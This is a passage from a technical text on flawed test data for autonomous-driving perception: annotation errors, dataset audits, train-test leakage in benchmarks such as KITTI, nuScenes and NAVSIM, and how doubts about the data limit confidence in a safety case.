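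Misplaced boxes often come from timing errors. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 metres per second travels three metres in that time. Datasets give all box positions for a single reference time, but annotators may fit a box to points that the lidar recorded earlier or later. If the points are 30 milliseconds late, the box is 0.9 metres too far forward. For a car 4.5 metres long, this box and the correct one have an intersection over union of 3.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.67. A detector that locates the car perfectly therefore fails a test that requires an overlap of 0.7.

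Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, looked for annotation errors in ten sequences each from Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private dataset. They estimated each object's motion and shifted its boxes to fit both that motion and the lidar points. Some original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel, and boxes near the vehicle were as badly affected as distant ones. The typical error is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the Argoverse 2 sequences with the fastest traffic.

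They then added random position errors of the size they had found to the Argoverse 2 validation labels. The average precision of VoxelNeXt, a lidar detector, fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop almost twice its 2.3-point lead over an earlier detector. Real timing errors are systematic, however, and a detector trained on boxes with the same shift may learn to reproduce it. It would then score well despite reporting the wrong positions on the road.

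Calibration errors have a similar effect. If engineers transfer labels from lidar to camera and the two sensors are misaligned by half a degree, the label for an object 50 metres away is off by 44 centimetres, about the width of a pedestrian. The interviewed practitioners said that missing timestamp checks and missing calibration data make labels imprecise when a vehicle combines several sensors.

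Some annotators disagree because they follow different labelling rules. Suppose a parked car hides the lower 60% of a pedestrian. One annotator boxes the whole body and another only the visible part. The two boxes overlap by 0.4, so at a required overlap of 0.5, a detection that exactly matches one box is correct under that rule but counts as both a miss and a false alarm under the other. If a test set mixes the two rules, no detector can get a perfect score for partly hidden people.

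### An example with 300 unlabelled pedestrians

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and the annotators leave 300 of them unlabelled. The detector misses 100 pedestrians, 60 of whom are unlabelled. Only the other 40 misses are counted, out of 9,700 labelled pedestrians, so the measured miss rate is 0.41%, while the true rate is 1%. The detector also finds the other 240 unlabelled pedestrians, and each of these correct detections is counted as a false alarm.

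The general formula is:

measured miss rate = true miss rate × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of all pedestrians who are unlabelled (3% in the example), and s is the share of pedestrians missed by the detector who are unlabelled (60%). If the annotators' errors are unrelated to the detector's, s is also 3%, and the measured rate is 97 ÷ 9,700, or exactly 1%. Missing labels therefore don't bias the miss rate if annotators are equally likely to overlook the pedestrians the detector misses and those it detects.

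Superfluous labels raise the measured miss rate when the detector correctly ignores the wrongly labeled objects. For example, a detector might miss 100 of 10,000 real pedestrians, or 1%, in a test set where annotators labeled all the real pedestrians but also marked 300 posters and statues as pedestrians. If the detector ignores the posters and statues, it appears to miss 400 of 10,300 pedestrians, or 3.9%. If it mistakes all of them for people, the measured miss rate is 0.97%, and the 300 false detections count as correct.

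Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a test against an imperfect reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of infected patients and the reference test detects 50%. If the two tests fail independently, the new test appears to detect 80%, which is correct. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports more generally that reference errors commonly make a classifier look less accurate than it is when they are unrelated to the classifier's own errors, but can make it look more accurate when the two are strongly correlated.

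In the pedestrian example, the correlation between being unlabelled and being missed is only 0.34. The highest possible correlation at these error rates is 0.57, at which all 100 missed people would be unlabelled and the measured miss rate would be zero. Developers who use one network to label the test data for another have particular reason to check for shared misses, because Gottschalk and colleagues found strong correlations between separately trained networks.

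### Hidden failure clusters

Errors shared by the annotators and the detector can also hide a cluster of failures. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 pedestrians wear dark clothing at night and stand partly behind other objects, so that both the annotators and the detector have trouble seeing them.

| Group | Pedestrians | Unlabelled | Missed | Both | True miss rate | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
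| Dark clothing, night, partly hidden | 200 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 35% | 8.3% |
| All others | 9,800 | 220 | 30 | 0 | 0.31% | 0.31% |

The group accounts for 70% of the detector's misses but only 25% of the misses recorded in the test results. A search for weak slices might still find the group, but developers would greatly underestimate the danger. If the annotators had instead overlooked 3% of pedestrians at random, about six people in the group would be unlabelled and its measured miss rate would still be about 35%.

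### Audits of driving datasets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. It used a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels and had five people review each label it checked. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the reviewers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 validation labels. Larger networks tended to repeat systematic errors in the labels. On the mislabelled images, they scored higher than small networks against the original labels but lower against the corrected ones.

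Two more recent audits cover driving data. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven object classes in all 7,481 KITTI training images and eight classes in Cityscapes. In the second audit, annotators first marked every possible object with a point, in three rounds so that later annotators could add objects that earlier ones had missed. Others drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. For the Cityscapes training images, the annotators only added missing objects to the existing labels.

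The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original labels. The broad count includes objects of any size that at least half of the judgments support. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall that at least 80% of the judgments support.

| Dataset | Original labels | Missing, broad count | Missing, strict count | Misplaced, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, seven classes | 39,597 | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
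| Cityscapes, eight classes | 62,649 | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| KITTI, pedestrians only | 896 | 76% | 9.3% | 9.9% |

The high figures for KITTI mostly reflect its labelling rules. Its makers deliberately left objects unlabelled in areas they marked as "don't care" regions. Excluding these regions reduces the strict count of missing pedestrians from 83 to 42 (about 5%). The strict count is the better estimate of annotators' mistakes, but it leaves out many people who matter for safety. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears less than 40 pixels high beyond about 31 metres.

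Wrong classes were much rarer, at 1.2% of the original labels in KITTI and 0.1% in Cityscapes by the strict count. Even the new labels are incomplete. When experts examined 600 randomly chosen KITTI images, they found that the original labels lacked 41.5% of all visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. For the Cityscapes validation images, the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%.

The choice of labels greatly affected detectors' scores. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, had an average precision of 78.5% against those labels and 27.3% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that had not been adapted to KITTI, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because many of its supposed false alarms were real objects. On Cityscapes, all six detectors scored higher with the new labels. Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first on KITTI, although Penquitt and colleagues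 describe the rankings as largely stable.

### How an audit finds missing labels

Relabelling everything is expensive, so many audits use a detector to suggest where to look. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, developed a method that looks for plausible objects without a human label. To find objects that annotators missed entirely, it works as follows:

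1. Run a lidar detector on the recording and link overlapping boxes in successive frames into tracks, each of which should follow one object.
2. Use existing labels to estimate how common each box volume and speed is for each class of object.
3. Remove every track that overlaps with a human label, along with tracks of only one or two boxes.
4. Score each remaining track by the average logarithm of its values from step 2, and show auditors the most plausible tracks first.

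In a worked example, annotators missed a truck that the detector found in two frames. The truck's box volumes, 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres, have plausibility values of 0.37 and 0.39, and its speed of 2 metres per second has a value of 0.21. The detection's score is the average of the natural logarithms of these three values, −1.17. A false detection whose size changes from frame to frame would usually score lower.

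Using a method that ranks possible label errors, Kang and colleagues found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes of a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. To measure how many errors the method misses, they checked all of a 15-second scene from another dataset. Annotators had missed 24 objects, and 18 of these were among the method's top ten suggestions for each object class. The method also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second near the vehicle, that both the labelling company and an internal audit had missed.

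The method can only suggest objects that the detector found at least a few times. Penquitt and colleagues measured this limit in their 2025 audit, in which 330 pedestrians who were large and clear enough had missing or badly placed labels. One detector's boxes covered at most 186 of them, and another's covered at most 260. When they also counted smaller pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors remained undetected.

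Auditors can find more label errors by accepting less confident boxes, but they then have to check many more boxes. In the 2026 audit, reviewing every box that matched no original label would have revealed more than 99% of the errors in KITTI, but only about one box in 56 pointed to a real error. Ranking the boxes by confidence and stopping at the best threshold revealed 62%, with more than half of the boxes pointing to real errors. Three specialised methods did worse than this ranking. Earlier studies had tested such methods mainly on errors that researchers had introduced deliberately. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports better results, including on real errors, for a network trained on simulated ones.

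Reviewers can also introduce new errors. Penquitt and colleagues found that asking 11 people only whether a box showed a pedestrian created more errors than it removed. Results improved when the researchers asked separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and collected more answers in unclear cases.

### Rechecking only the apparent mistakes

Rechecking only the cases in which the detector disagrees with the labels can make the measured miss rate less accurate. In the example, these cases are the 40 measured misses and the supposed false alarms, which include the 240 unlabelled people whom the detector found. If reviewers confirm the 40 misses and add labels for the 240 people, the measured miss rate becomes 40 ÷ 9,940, or 0.40%, which is slightly farther from the true 1% than it was before the correction.

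Reviewers never check the 60 people whom both the annotators and the detector missed, because no box marks them. Rechecking apparent misses can show that the detector was right, but it cannot reveal further misses. Comparing two detectors is also unfair if reviewers recheck the apparent mistakes of only one.

Developers can avoid this bias by examining a random sample of images in full. In the audit of *CROWD* (2026), a dataset of dashcam recordings with automatic labels, the reviewer examined each selected frame in full, judging every existing box and drawing a new one around every person, vehicle, traffic light or stop sign that had none.

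In the pedestrian example, images containing 1,000 pedestrians in total would include about six whom both the annotators and the detector missed. The 95% confidence interval for their share of all pedestrians is 0.2% to 1.3%. Adding the 0.4% of all pedestrians whom the annotators labeled but the detector missed gives a miss rate of about 0.6% to 1.7%, a range that includes the true rate. The calculation assumes that cases are independent and that reviewers find every pedestrian.

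### Failure rates below the label-error rate

Even if the detector had found all 9,700 labelled pedestrians, it could still have missed all 300 unlabelled ones, so its true miss rate could be as high as 3%. A larger test set with the same share of unlabelled people would not lower this limit. The test therefore cannot confirm a miss rate of 0.01% unless the developers show that the detector found almost all of the unlabelled people.

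Extra labels are easier to deal with. If 0.1% of the pedestrian labels mark posters, even a perfect detector appears to miss 0.1% of pedestrians, but a reviewer can find the mistaken labels among the apparent misses and correct them.

It takes much more work to show that at most one pedestrian in 10,000 is missed by both the annotators and the detector. By the zero-failure formula, reviewers would have to examine randomly chosen scenes with about 30,000 independent pedestrians and find none that both had missed. They would also have to see people whom the first annotators could not.

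A second annotator who works from the same images may not reveal how many pedestrians the labels omit, because both annotators can overlook the same people. Suppose each annotator labels 9,700 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 9,600 pedestrians appear on both lists. The combined list then has 9,800 pedestrians and lacks 200. If we assumed that the annotators' omissions were independent, we would estimate the total as 9,700 × 9,700 ÷ 9,600, or about 9,801, and conclude that the combined list lacked only one pedestrian.

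Statistical corrections have the same weakness. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* examines several methods for correcting a medical test's measured accuracy. All of them performed poorly when the test's errors were correlated with the reference's.

A reference from another viewpoint offers better protection. Zhu and colleagues recorded an intersection with a drone, a roadside lidar and a lidar on a car, and their annotators used all three to label vehicles. They also drove a second car with its own lidar through the scene. They knew its dimensions from the manufacturer and could calculate its position without human labels. This independently checks box positions, but only for one car. Measuring how many pedestrians the annotators overlooked would require people in known places, including the dark and partly hidden places where both annotators and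 detectors tend to miss them. Automatic references need checks too. Hoss and colleagues warn that rare errors in these references may not matter in a small experiment but become likely to affect the results over the distances that safety claims require.

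## When test data are not separate from development

A component can score well on a test set because of leakage, which is any path by which information about the set reaches the component or its developers before the test. ISO/PAS 8800 lists independence among the properties of a safe dataset. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, datasets are independent if their sources and collection methods sufficiently prevent information from passing between them. Common violations are putting consecutive video frames into different sets and recording all the sets on the same city streets. Test images can also end up in the data that another company used to pretrain part of the component. Developers can cause leakage by repeatedly tuning the component to one test set.

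### Near-identical frames

Leakage happens most easily when developers split a recording at random, frame by frame. If a camera records two frames per second and they assign 70% of the frames to training, a test frame has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having a training frame half a second before or after it.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured how much leaked images raise a detector's score. They trained a detector on five of the seven recorded sequences in Cirrus, a Volvo Cars dataset, and tested it on the other two. They then copied a growing share of the 1,790 test images into the training set, each time removing the same number of other training images. The detector's mAP was 0.486 with no test images leaked, 0.595 with 10% leaked and 0.835 with all of them leaked.

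The increase at 10% is larger than the leaked images alone would produce. If they scored 0.835 and the other 90% still scored 0.486, the average would be about 0.52. This comparison is rough because mAP is not an average over images, but it suggests that the detector also improved on test images that resembled the leaked ones. Some of that improvement may be genuine learning about the two test sequences, but it would still mislead a developer who wanted to know how the detector performs on other roads.

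Babu and colleagues used perceptual hashing to find near-identical images. This method reduces each image to a short string of bits that describes its coarse content, so similar images have similar strings. They counted two images as similar if at most 10 bits differed. They split Cirrus by sequence and found only 47 similar pairs of a training image and a test image. They split KITTI's labelled images by file number, with the first 5,231 for training and the other 2,250 for testing, and found about 27,000 such pairs, including 851 with identical hashes.

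Images 1,453 and 5,442, for example, are identical, so the numbering evidently doesn't follow the order of the drives. Babu and colleagues conclude that studies using KITTI contain a systematic error. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they made this split themselves and did not examine KITTI's official test set.

They also propose a check that needs no hashing. Developers deliberately add test images to the training data in steps, and suspect existing leakage if the score rises by less than 5% in either of the first two. On KITTI it rose by 0.5% and 1.2%. But the KITTI detector started with an mAP of 0.852, and scores on an easy dataset might rise slowly even without leakage, so the hash counts are better evidence.

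In tests on satellite images, *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found that perceptual hashing gave fewer false matches than average hashing, a simpler method. Neither method is designed to match two photographs of the same junction taken from opposite lanes, or by day and by night. Developers need the vehicle's recorded positions to find repeated places.

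### The same streets in both sets

The best-documented case concerns online mapping, in which a network predicts the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the vehicle from its sensors, without a stored map. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined the two datasets that researchers use most for this task, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Their makers assigned whole drives to training, validation or test data, so frames from one drive never appear in two sets, but the vehicles often returned to the same streets.

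In nuScenes, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45.0% and 41.9%. A network can therefore recognise a place by its buildings or signs and reproduce the map it learned there. Lilja and colleagues show examples in which a network correctly drew road edges and lane dividers hidden behind trucks, although it used only the current images.

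Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *StreamMapNet*, measured the overlap by area. Counting all ground within 30 metres of the vehicle's path as covered, they found that training drives covered 85% of the validation area in nuScenes and 54% in Argoverse 2. Overlap by area can differ considerably from the share of validation samples that are close to a training sample, even for the same split. The alternative nuScenes split that Yuan and colleagues recommend has an overlap of 11% by area, but only 2.1% of its validation samples are within 5 metres of a training sample, according to *MapLightning* (2026).

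Lilja and colleagues drew new boundaries by hand so that each part of a city belongs to only one set. They kept the proportions of residential, commercial and industrial areas similar across the sets, and did the same for weather and time of day in nuScenes. Where a nuScenes drive crossed a boundary, they cut it in two. In this "Near Extrapolation" split, about 1% of validation and test samples in nuScenes, and none in Argoverse 2, are within 5 metres of a training sample. A second design, "Far Extrapolation", puts whole cities or districts into different sets.

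The scores are again mAP, but for lines instead of boxes. A predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance from the true line is below a threshold. This distance is the average gap between points on one line and the nearest points on the other. For each type of line,

mAP = (AP at 0.5 m + AP at 1.0 m + AP at 1.5 m) ÷ 3

and the overall score is the mean over the three types. The table compares networks trained and scored on the original split with the same designs trained and scored on the Near Extrapolation split.

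| Dataset | Method | Scored on | Original split | Separate split | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | MapTR, small version | test | 42.4 | 11.1 | 31.3 |
| nuScenes | MapTR | validation | 48.8 | 19.0 | 29.8 |
| nuScenes | MapTRv2, cameras | test | 72.7 | 26.2 | 46.5 |
| nuScenes | MapTRv2 with lidar | test | 65.8 | 20.1 | 45.7 |
| nuScenes | StreamMapNet | test | 74.4 | 27.9 | 46.5 |
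| Argoverse 2 | MapTR | validation | 63.6 | 48.0 | 15.6 |
| Argoverse 2 | MapTRv2, cameras | test | 65.3 | 55.2 | 10.1 |
| Argoverse 2 | StreamMapNet | test | 60.8 | 52.6 | 8.2 |

With whole cities or districts held out, scores were lower still. MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

The two splits have different test samples, so some of the loss could come from harder streets. Two results suggest that most of it on nuScenes comes from the network having memorized streets. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives. Its score rose by as much as 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the separate one, so the extra frames helped almost only on streets the network had already seen. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) presents a network that combines aerial photographs with the vehicle's sensors. The network scored 84.4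 on the original nuScenes split but only 54.0 on the validation samples outside the training area, close to its 54.7 on a separate split. Aerial photographs make the leakage worse because the network receives the same picture of a place in training and testing.

Some design conclusions also changed on the separate splits. Mapping networks have to convert camera images into a view from above, and MapTR had found GKT to be the best conversion method. On the separate nuScenes split, GKT scored 19.0 and two alternatives scored 20.6 and 21.0, differences too small to show which method is best. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an additional task had raised its score on the original nuScenes split from 56.6 to 59.8. On the separate splits, the additional task produced no significant gain on nuScenes and no gain on Argoverse 2.

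The ranking of complete methods stayed largely the same. Someone choosing between MapTR and MapTRv2 would have made the same choice with either split. For a safety claim, the level of performance matters more than the ranking, and the original nuScenes split overstated performance on new streets by a factor of two or more.

### Adoption of the new splits

Researchers were slow to change their practice. In November 2025, *Polymap* noted that most mapping methods still used the original nuScenes split. Several papers from 2026 use separate splits. *D2HDMap* adopts the one Yuan and colleagues recommend, *MapLightning* uses Near Extrapolation by default, and *AerialFusionMapNet* treats a separate split as its main benchmark. *ReSMap* reports results on both kinds of split and leads on both. These examples show that the practice is spreading, but not what share of new papers follows it.

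The new KITScenes dataset is designed to keep test data separate from development data. According to *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the test scenes are at least 50 metres from the rest, and the dataset's makers do not publish the maps of the test area.

Training and test data still often overlap in benchmarks for end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data directly into a planned path. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark of this kind, were within 4 metres of a training scene.

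### Does this affect the detection of moving objects?

The nuScenes and Argoverse 2 splits were designed mainly for detecting objects and predicting their motion. Yuan and colleagues suggest that overlap may be harmless for detection because different cars and people are on the street each time. *Polymap* states this as fact, but neither tested it. There are reasons to doubt it, since parked cars can stay in place between two drives, and a detector that has learned what a particular street looks like when empty might raise fewer false alarms there.

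Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive, a network that detects objects, draws a map and plans a path, on the original nuScenes split and on a geographically separate one. On the separate split, its detection mAP fell 22%, from 0.418 to 0.328, and its mapping score fell 59%. The detection result is consistent with leakage, but the two splits contain different test scenes. The network also learns its tasks together, so problems with mapping may have affected detection.

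Stronger evidence comes from car detection with a single camera. Some detectors first use a depth network to estimate the distance of every pixel, then search the resulting artificial point cloud for cars. Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020), in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, found that 1,226 (32.5%) of the 3,769 KITTI images commonly used for validation were also in the usual training set for depth networks. Researchers had kept the validation images out of the detector's own training data but had overlooked the depth network's training data.

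The effect was large. PatchNet, one of these detectors, scored 31.6% AP for easily visible cars on the validation images but 14.0% on KITTI's official test set, whose labels are not public. Simonelli and colleagues then retrained the depth network without any image taken within 200 metres of the detection data. PatchNet's validation score fell by 10.8 points and its test score by only 3.1, so the lost overlap probably caused most of the validation drop.

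A gap of 9.9 points remained, compared with about 3 to 5 points for detectors that use the image alone. Simonelli and colleagues suspect that streets in the same city look alike even when far apart. Researchers had also used the validation images to develop these detectors, and this could explain some of the gap.

Poh and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on planning. They trained NAVSIM planners on either the original split or a separate one, then compared them on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had seen in training. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises collisions and leaving the road. With the separate split, three planners that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, and one without sensors scored 1.5 lower. DiffusionDrive, which lost the most, scored 6.9 points lower at places where an original training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7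 lower elsewhere. Leaving the road accounted for 3.9 of its 6.0 lost points and collisions on the road for 1.4, so the planner had probably memorised mostly the layout of the road.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, argue that geographic splits do not support the idea that such planners overfit to places. According to Poh and colleagues, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, and the score of a planner called DrivoR did not fall on a benchmark with partly computer-generated images. Poh and colleagues repeated the test on recorded images with two other planners, which lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. In their comparison of splits, DrivoR's score also fell, by 3.4 points. Memory therefore does seem to raise scores on recorded scenes, but whether it does so on computer-generated ones remains an open question.

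Löwens and colleagues also show that a planner can score highly on NAVSIM without seeing the current traffic. They replaced the camera images used by the planner DrivoR with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. The modified planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored information. A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a planner detects moving objects. The experiment was possible only because nearly all test scenes are at places that training drives had visited.

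### Test images in pretraining data

Many developers start from a large network pretrained by another organisation on images from the internet. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) compiles the overlaps that makers of such networks found between their own training data and test sets. For CLIP, which Gannamaneni and colleagues used to tag pedestrians, the overlap reached 21.5% on one test set. For LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions, it was between 1% and 5%, depending on the test set. The makers often concluded that the overlap hardly affected their results, but the paper calls for independent checks because people now use these networks for many other tasks.

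Driving datasets that have been public for years could be in such collections too. A developer who downloads a pretrained network usually cannot search its training data, and splitting a dataset by location does not help if the network has already seen images from both the training and test areas. If the network did not see the labels, the harm is smaller, but it may still have learned to represent those streets unusually well. CLIP's developers found no substantial overlap with test sets created after they had collected their data. New, unpublished recordings are therefore the safest test data.

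### Repeated use of one test set

Information can also leak even when no test image enters the training data. Suppose 100 versions of a component all have a true failure rate of 1%, and developers test each on the same 10,000 independent inputs. The measured rates vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The lowest measured rate among the 100 will average about 0.76%, although that version is no better than the others. With 20 versions, the lowest would average about 0.82%.

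This calculation assumes that the versions' scores vary independently, but successive versions make many of the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between scores is 0.75, the bias is half as large, and the best of 100 versions would score about 0.88%.

Similarity between versions may help explain why replication studies have found less harm from reusing test data than many researchers feared. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the procedure used for the original, which researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. The team attributed the fall to slightly harder images rather than to repeated tuning. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*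 (2019) compared scores from more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which participants tune against one part of the test data and the organisers rank them on another. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These studies mostly concern people who saw only an overall score. A team that inspects and repairs every failure on the test set learns far more about that set, as in the earlier example of replaying a million kilometres. The studies also concern error rates of several per cent, and a small bias matters more if the requirement is one failure in a million.

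If the number of evaluations is limited, the bias can be calculated. Suppose an independent tester tells developers only whether a version passed without a failure, and they may submit up to 20 versions. To keep the chance of accepting an inadequate version below 5%, each version's chance of passing by luck must be at most 0.25%. By the zero-failure formula, this takes about 6 ÷ p tests instead of 3 ÷ p. For a target of one failure in a million inputs, the test set grows from 3 million independent inputs to 6 million. This calculation would no longer hold if the tester also revealed which inputs failed.

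### Separation and its cost

Developers can avoid sharing near-identical frames between sets by keeping each sequence in a single set, and can avoid sharing streets by doing the same with whole areas. How wide the gap between areas has to be is less clear. In the NAVSIM experiment, the advantage of having trained nearby was largest within 2 metres and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres. When Lilja and colleagues took their separate nuScenes split and removed all test samples within 60 metres of a training sample, MapTRv2's score fell only from 26.2 to 25.8. The KITTI result suggests that even 200 metres may not be enough if streets look alike.

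Withholding the labels protects a test set better than asking developers not to use them. Yuan and colleagues didn't create a separate test set, because every map in the two datasets is already public. Even a withheld set becomes a less reliable test as developers learn from their scores, so they eventually need new recordings, which also reflect changes in traffic.

Separating data by place can also change the mix of conditions. In the NAVSIM split by Poh and colleagues, Las Vegas makes up 55.6% of the test scenes, up from 33.5%. Developers would have to reweight the results before comparing them with operation.

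A strict split can also make the test harder than the intended use. A robotaxi fleet may spend most of its time on streets where its developers have recorded training data, in which case better performance on those streets is a real advantage. Suppose a component misses 0.5% of pedestrians on familiar streets and 1.5% on new ones, and 90% of the fleet's driving is on familiar streets. The miss rate in operation is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 1.5%, or 0.6%. Testing only on new streets would overstate this rate as 1.5%, while testing only on familiar streets would understate it slightly as 0.5%. For a car sold to private owners across a country, the share of new streets would be much higher.

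Developers can measure both rates and weight them by the planned use. Test drives on familiar streets should take place after the training drives, preferably weeks or months later, so that parked cars and roadworks have changed. KITScenes includes scenes in which the road changed after mapping. A network that relies on memory would probably draw the old road in those scenes.

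## How doubts about the data limit a safety claim

Developers can audit labels, keep training and test streets separate, and compare their recordings with real traffic, but some doubt about the three premises usually remains. They should therefore claim less confidence in a safety case than the test result alone would justify. If they can estimate the doubt, they can use probability theory to calculate how much less.

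### A pass on data that may be flawed

Suppose an assessor thinks a detector is equally likely to be good, meaning that it meets its target miss rate, or bad. If the test data are sound, 95% of good detectors and 5% of bad ones pass. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a detector is good once it has passed:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the data are flawed, for example because the annotators overlooked the same people as the detector. Suppose also that 95% of detectors, good or bad, pass on flawed data. A bad detector then has a 23% chance of passing (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95), and the assessor's confidence after a pass is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.23), or about 80%.

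A stricter test hardly raises the assessor's confidence. Even if no bad detector could pass on sound data, a bad detector would still have a 19% chance of passing because of a flaw in the data, and the assessor's confidence would be only 83%. With these pass rates and even starting odds, confidence cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + f), where f is the chance of such a flaw. To reach 95%, f has to be about 5% or less, however many images the test set contains. Better starting odds raise the limit, but the assessor needs separate evidence to justify them, as in conservative Bayesian inference.

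A pass also raises the chance that the data are flawed from 20% to 32%, because half of all detectors pass on sound data and 95% pass on flawed data. A failure remains almost as informative as it would be if the data were certainly sound. A detector that fails has about a 6% chance of being good, compared with 5% on sound data, because the flaw in the example only helps detectors pass. Posters labelled as pedestrians would instead make good detectors more likely to fail, so a failure would be less informative.

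The table shows the assessor's confidence if the detector also passes a second test, assuming the two results are otherwise independent for detectors of the same kind.

| Further test that the detector passes | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 80.5% |
| Equally strong test on the same data | 83.2% |
| Equally strong test on a second dataset, with a 10% chance of a flaw common to both | 89.1% |
| Weak test on certainly sound data, which 40% of bad detectors pass | 90.7% |
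| Equally strong test on a second dataset, with its own separate 20% chance of a flaw | 94.5% |

In the third row, each dataset still has a 20% chance of being flawed overall. Running the weak test raises confidence more than repeating the strong test on doubtful data.

The remaining doubt can also account for most of the expected risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe a formula that adds the risk if an argument is correct to the risk if it is not, each weighted by the probability of that case. Suppose good detectors miss 0.01% of pedestrians and bad ones miss 1%. With 80.5% confidence that a detector is good, its expected miss rate is about 0.2%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the detector is bad.

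If an assessor has a 5% doubt about the proportions, 10% about the untested inputs and 5% about the labels and their separation from development, the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 20%, even if the doubts are related. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding up doubts throughout a safety case, because the calculated confidence becomes very low near the top, but they consider it appropriate for some steps. Adding doubts suits the three premises here because the inference needs all of them.

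### Defeaters

An assessor who reads only "20% doubt" cannot tell what the developers should fix. Safety engineers therefore record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt an argument. For example, a defeater for a claim about proportions might be that all the night recordings come from well-lit streets, and one for a claim about labels might be that the annotators saw only the test vehicle's own images. Developers could answer the first by recording on dark streets and testing again.

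In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, engineers have to resolve every "defeater", or doubt about the safety argument, or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. They must consider small doubts together, so ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool may be acceptable while a hundred are not. Assessors assign probabilities only after this step. A 20% chance that the test data cannot distinguish good detectors from bad ones would hardly be negligible, so developers using this method would have to improve the data before anyone calculated a confidence of 80%.

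Counting defeaters doesn't give a probability. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, discuss a method that expresses confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the total. They point out that eliminating three of five defeaters does not mean 60% confidence. The two remaining defeaters might be trivial, or either might invalidate the whole test.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

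A probability of 50% can mean that a detector failed half of 10,000 tests or that nobody has tested it. Subjective logic separates these cases by dividing confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

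The expected probability that the claim holds is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty. That share is called the base rate and is usually one half.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so its recall was 95.66%. The formulas give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is this small because the formula depends only on the number of cones and treats each one as a separate observation.

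Herd, Heinemann and colleagues then add uncertainty because they may know too little about the quality of the dataset. They do not explain how they chose the amount, which can matter more than the test result. The table shows the effect of increasing the uncertainty while keeping the ratio of belief to disbelief the same.

| Uncertainty | Number of cones that would give the same uncertainty | Expected recall |
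|---|---|---|
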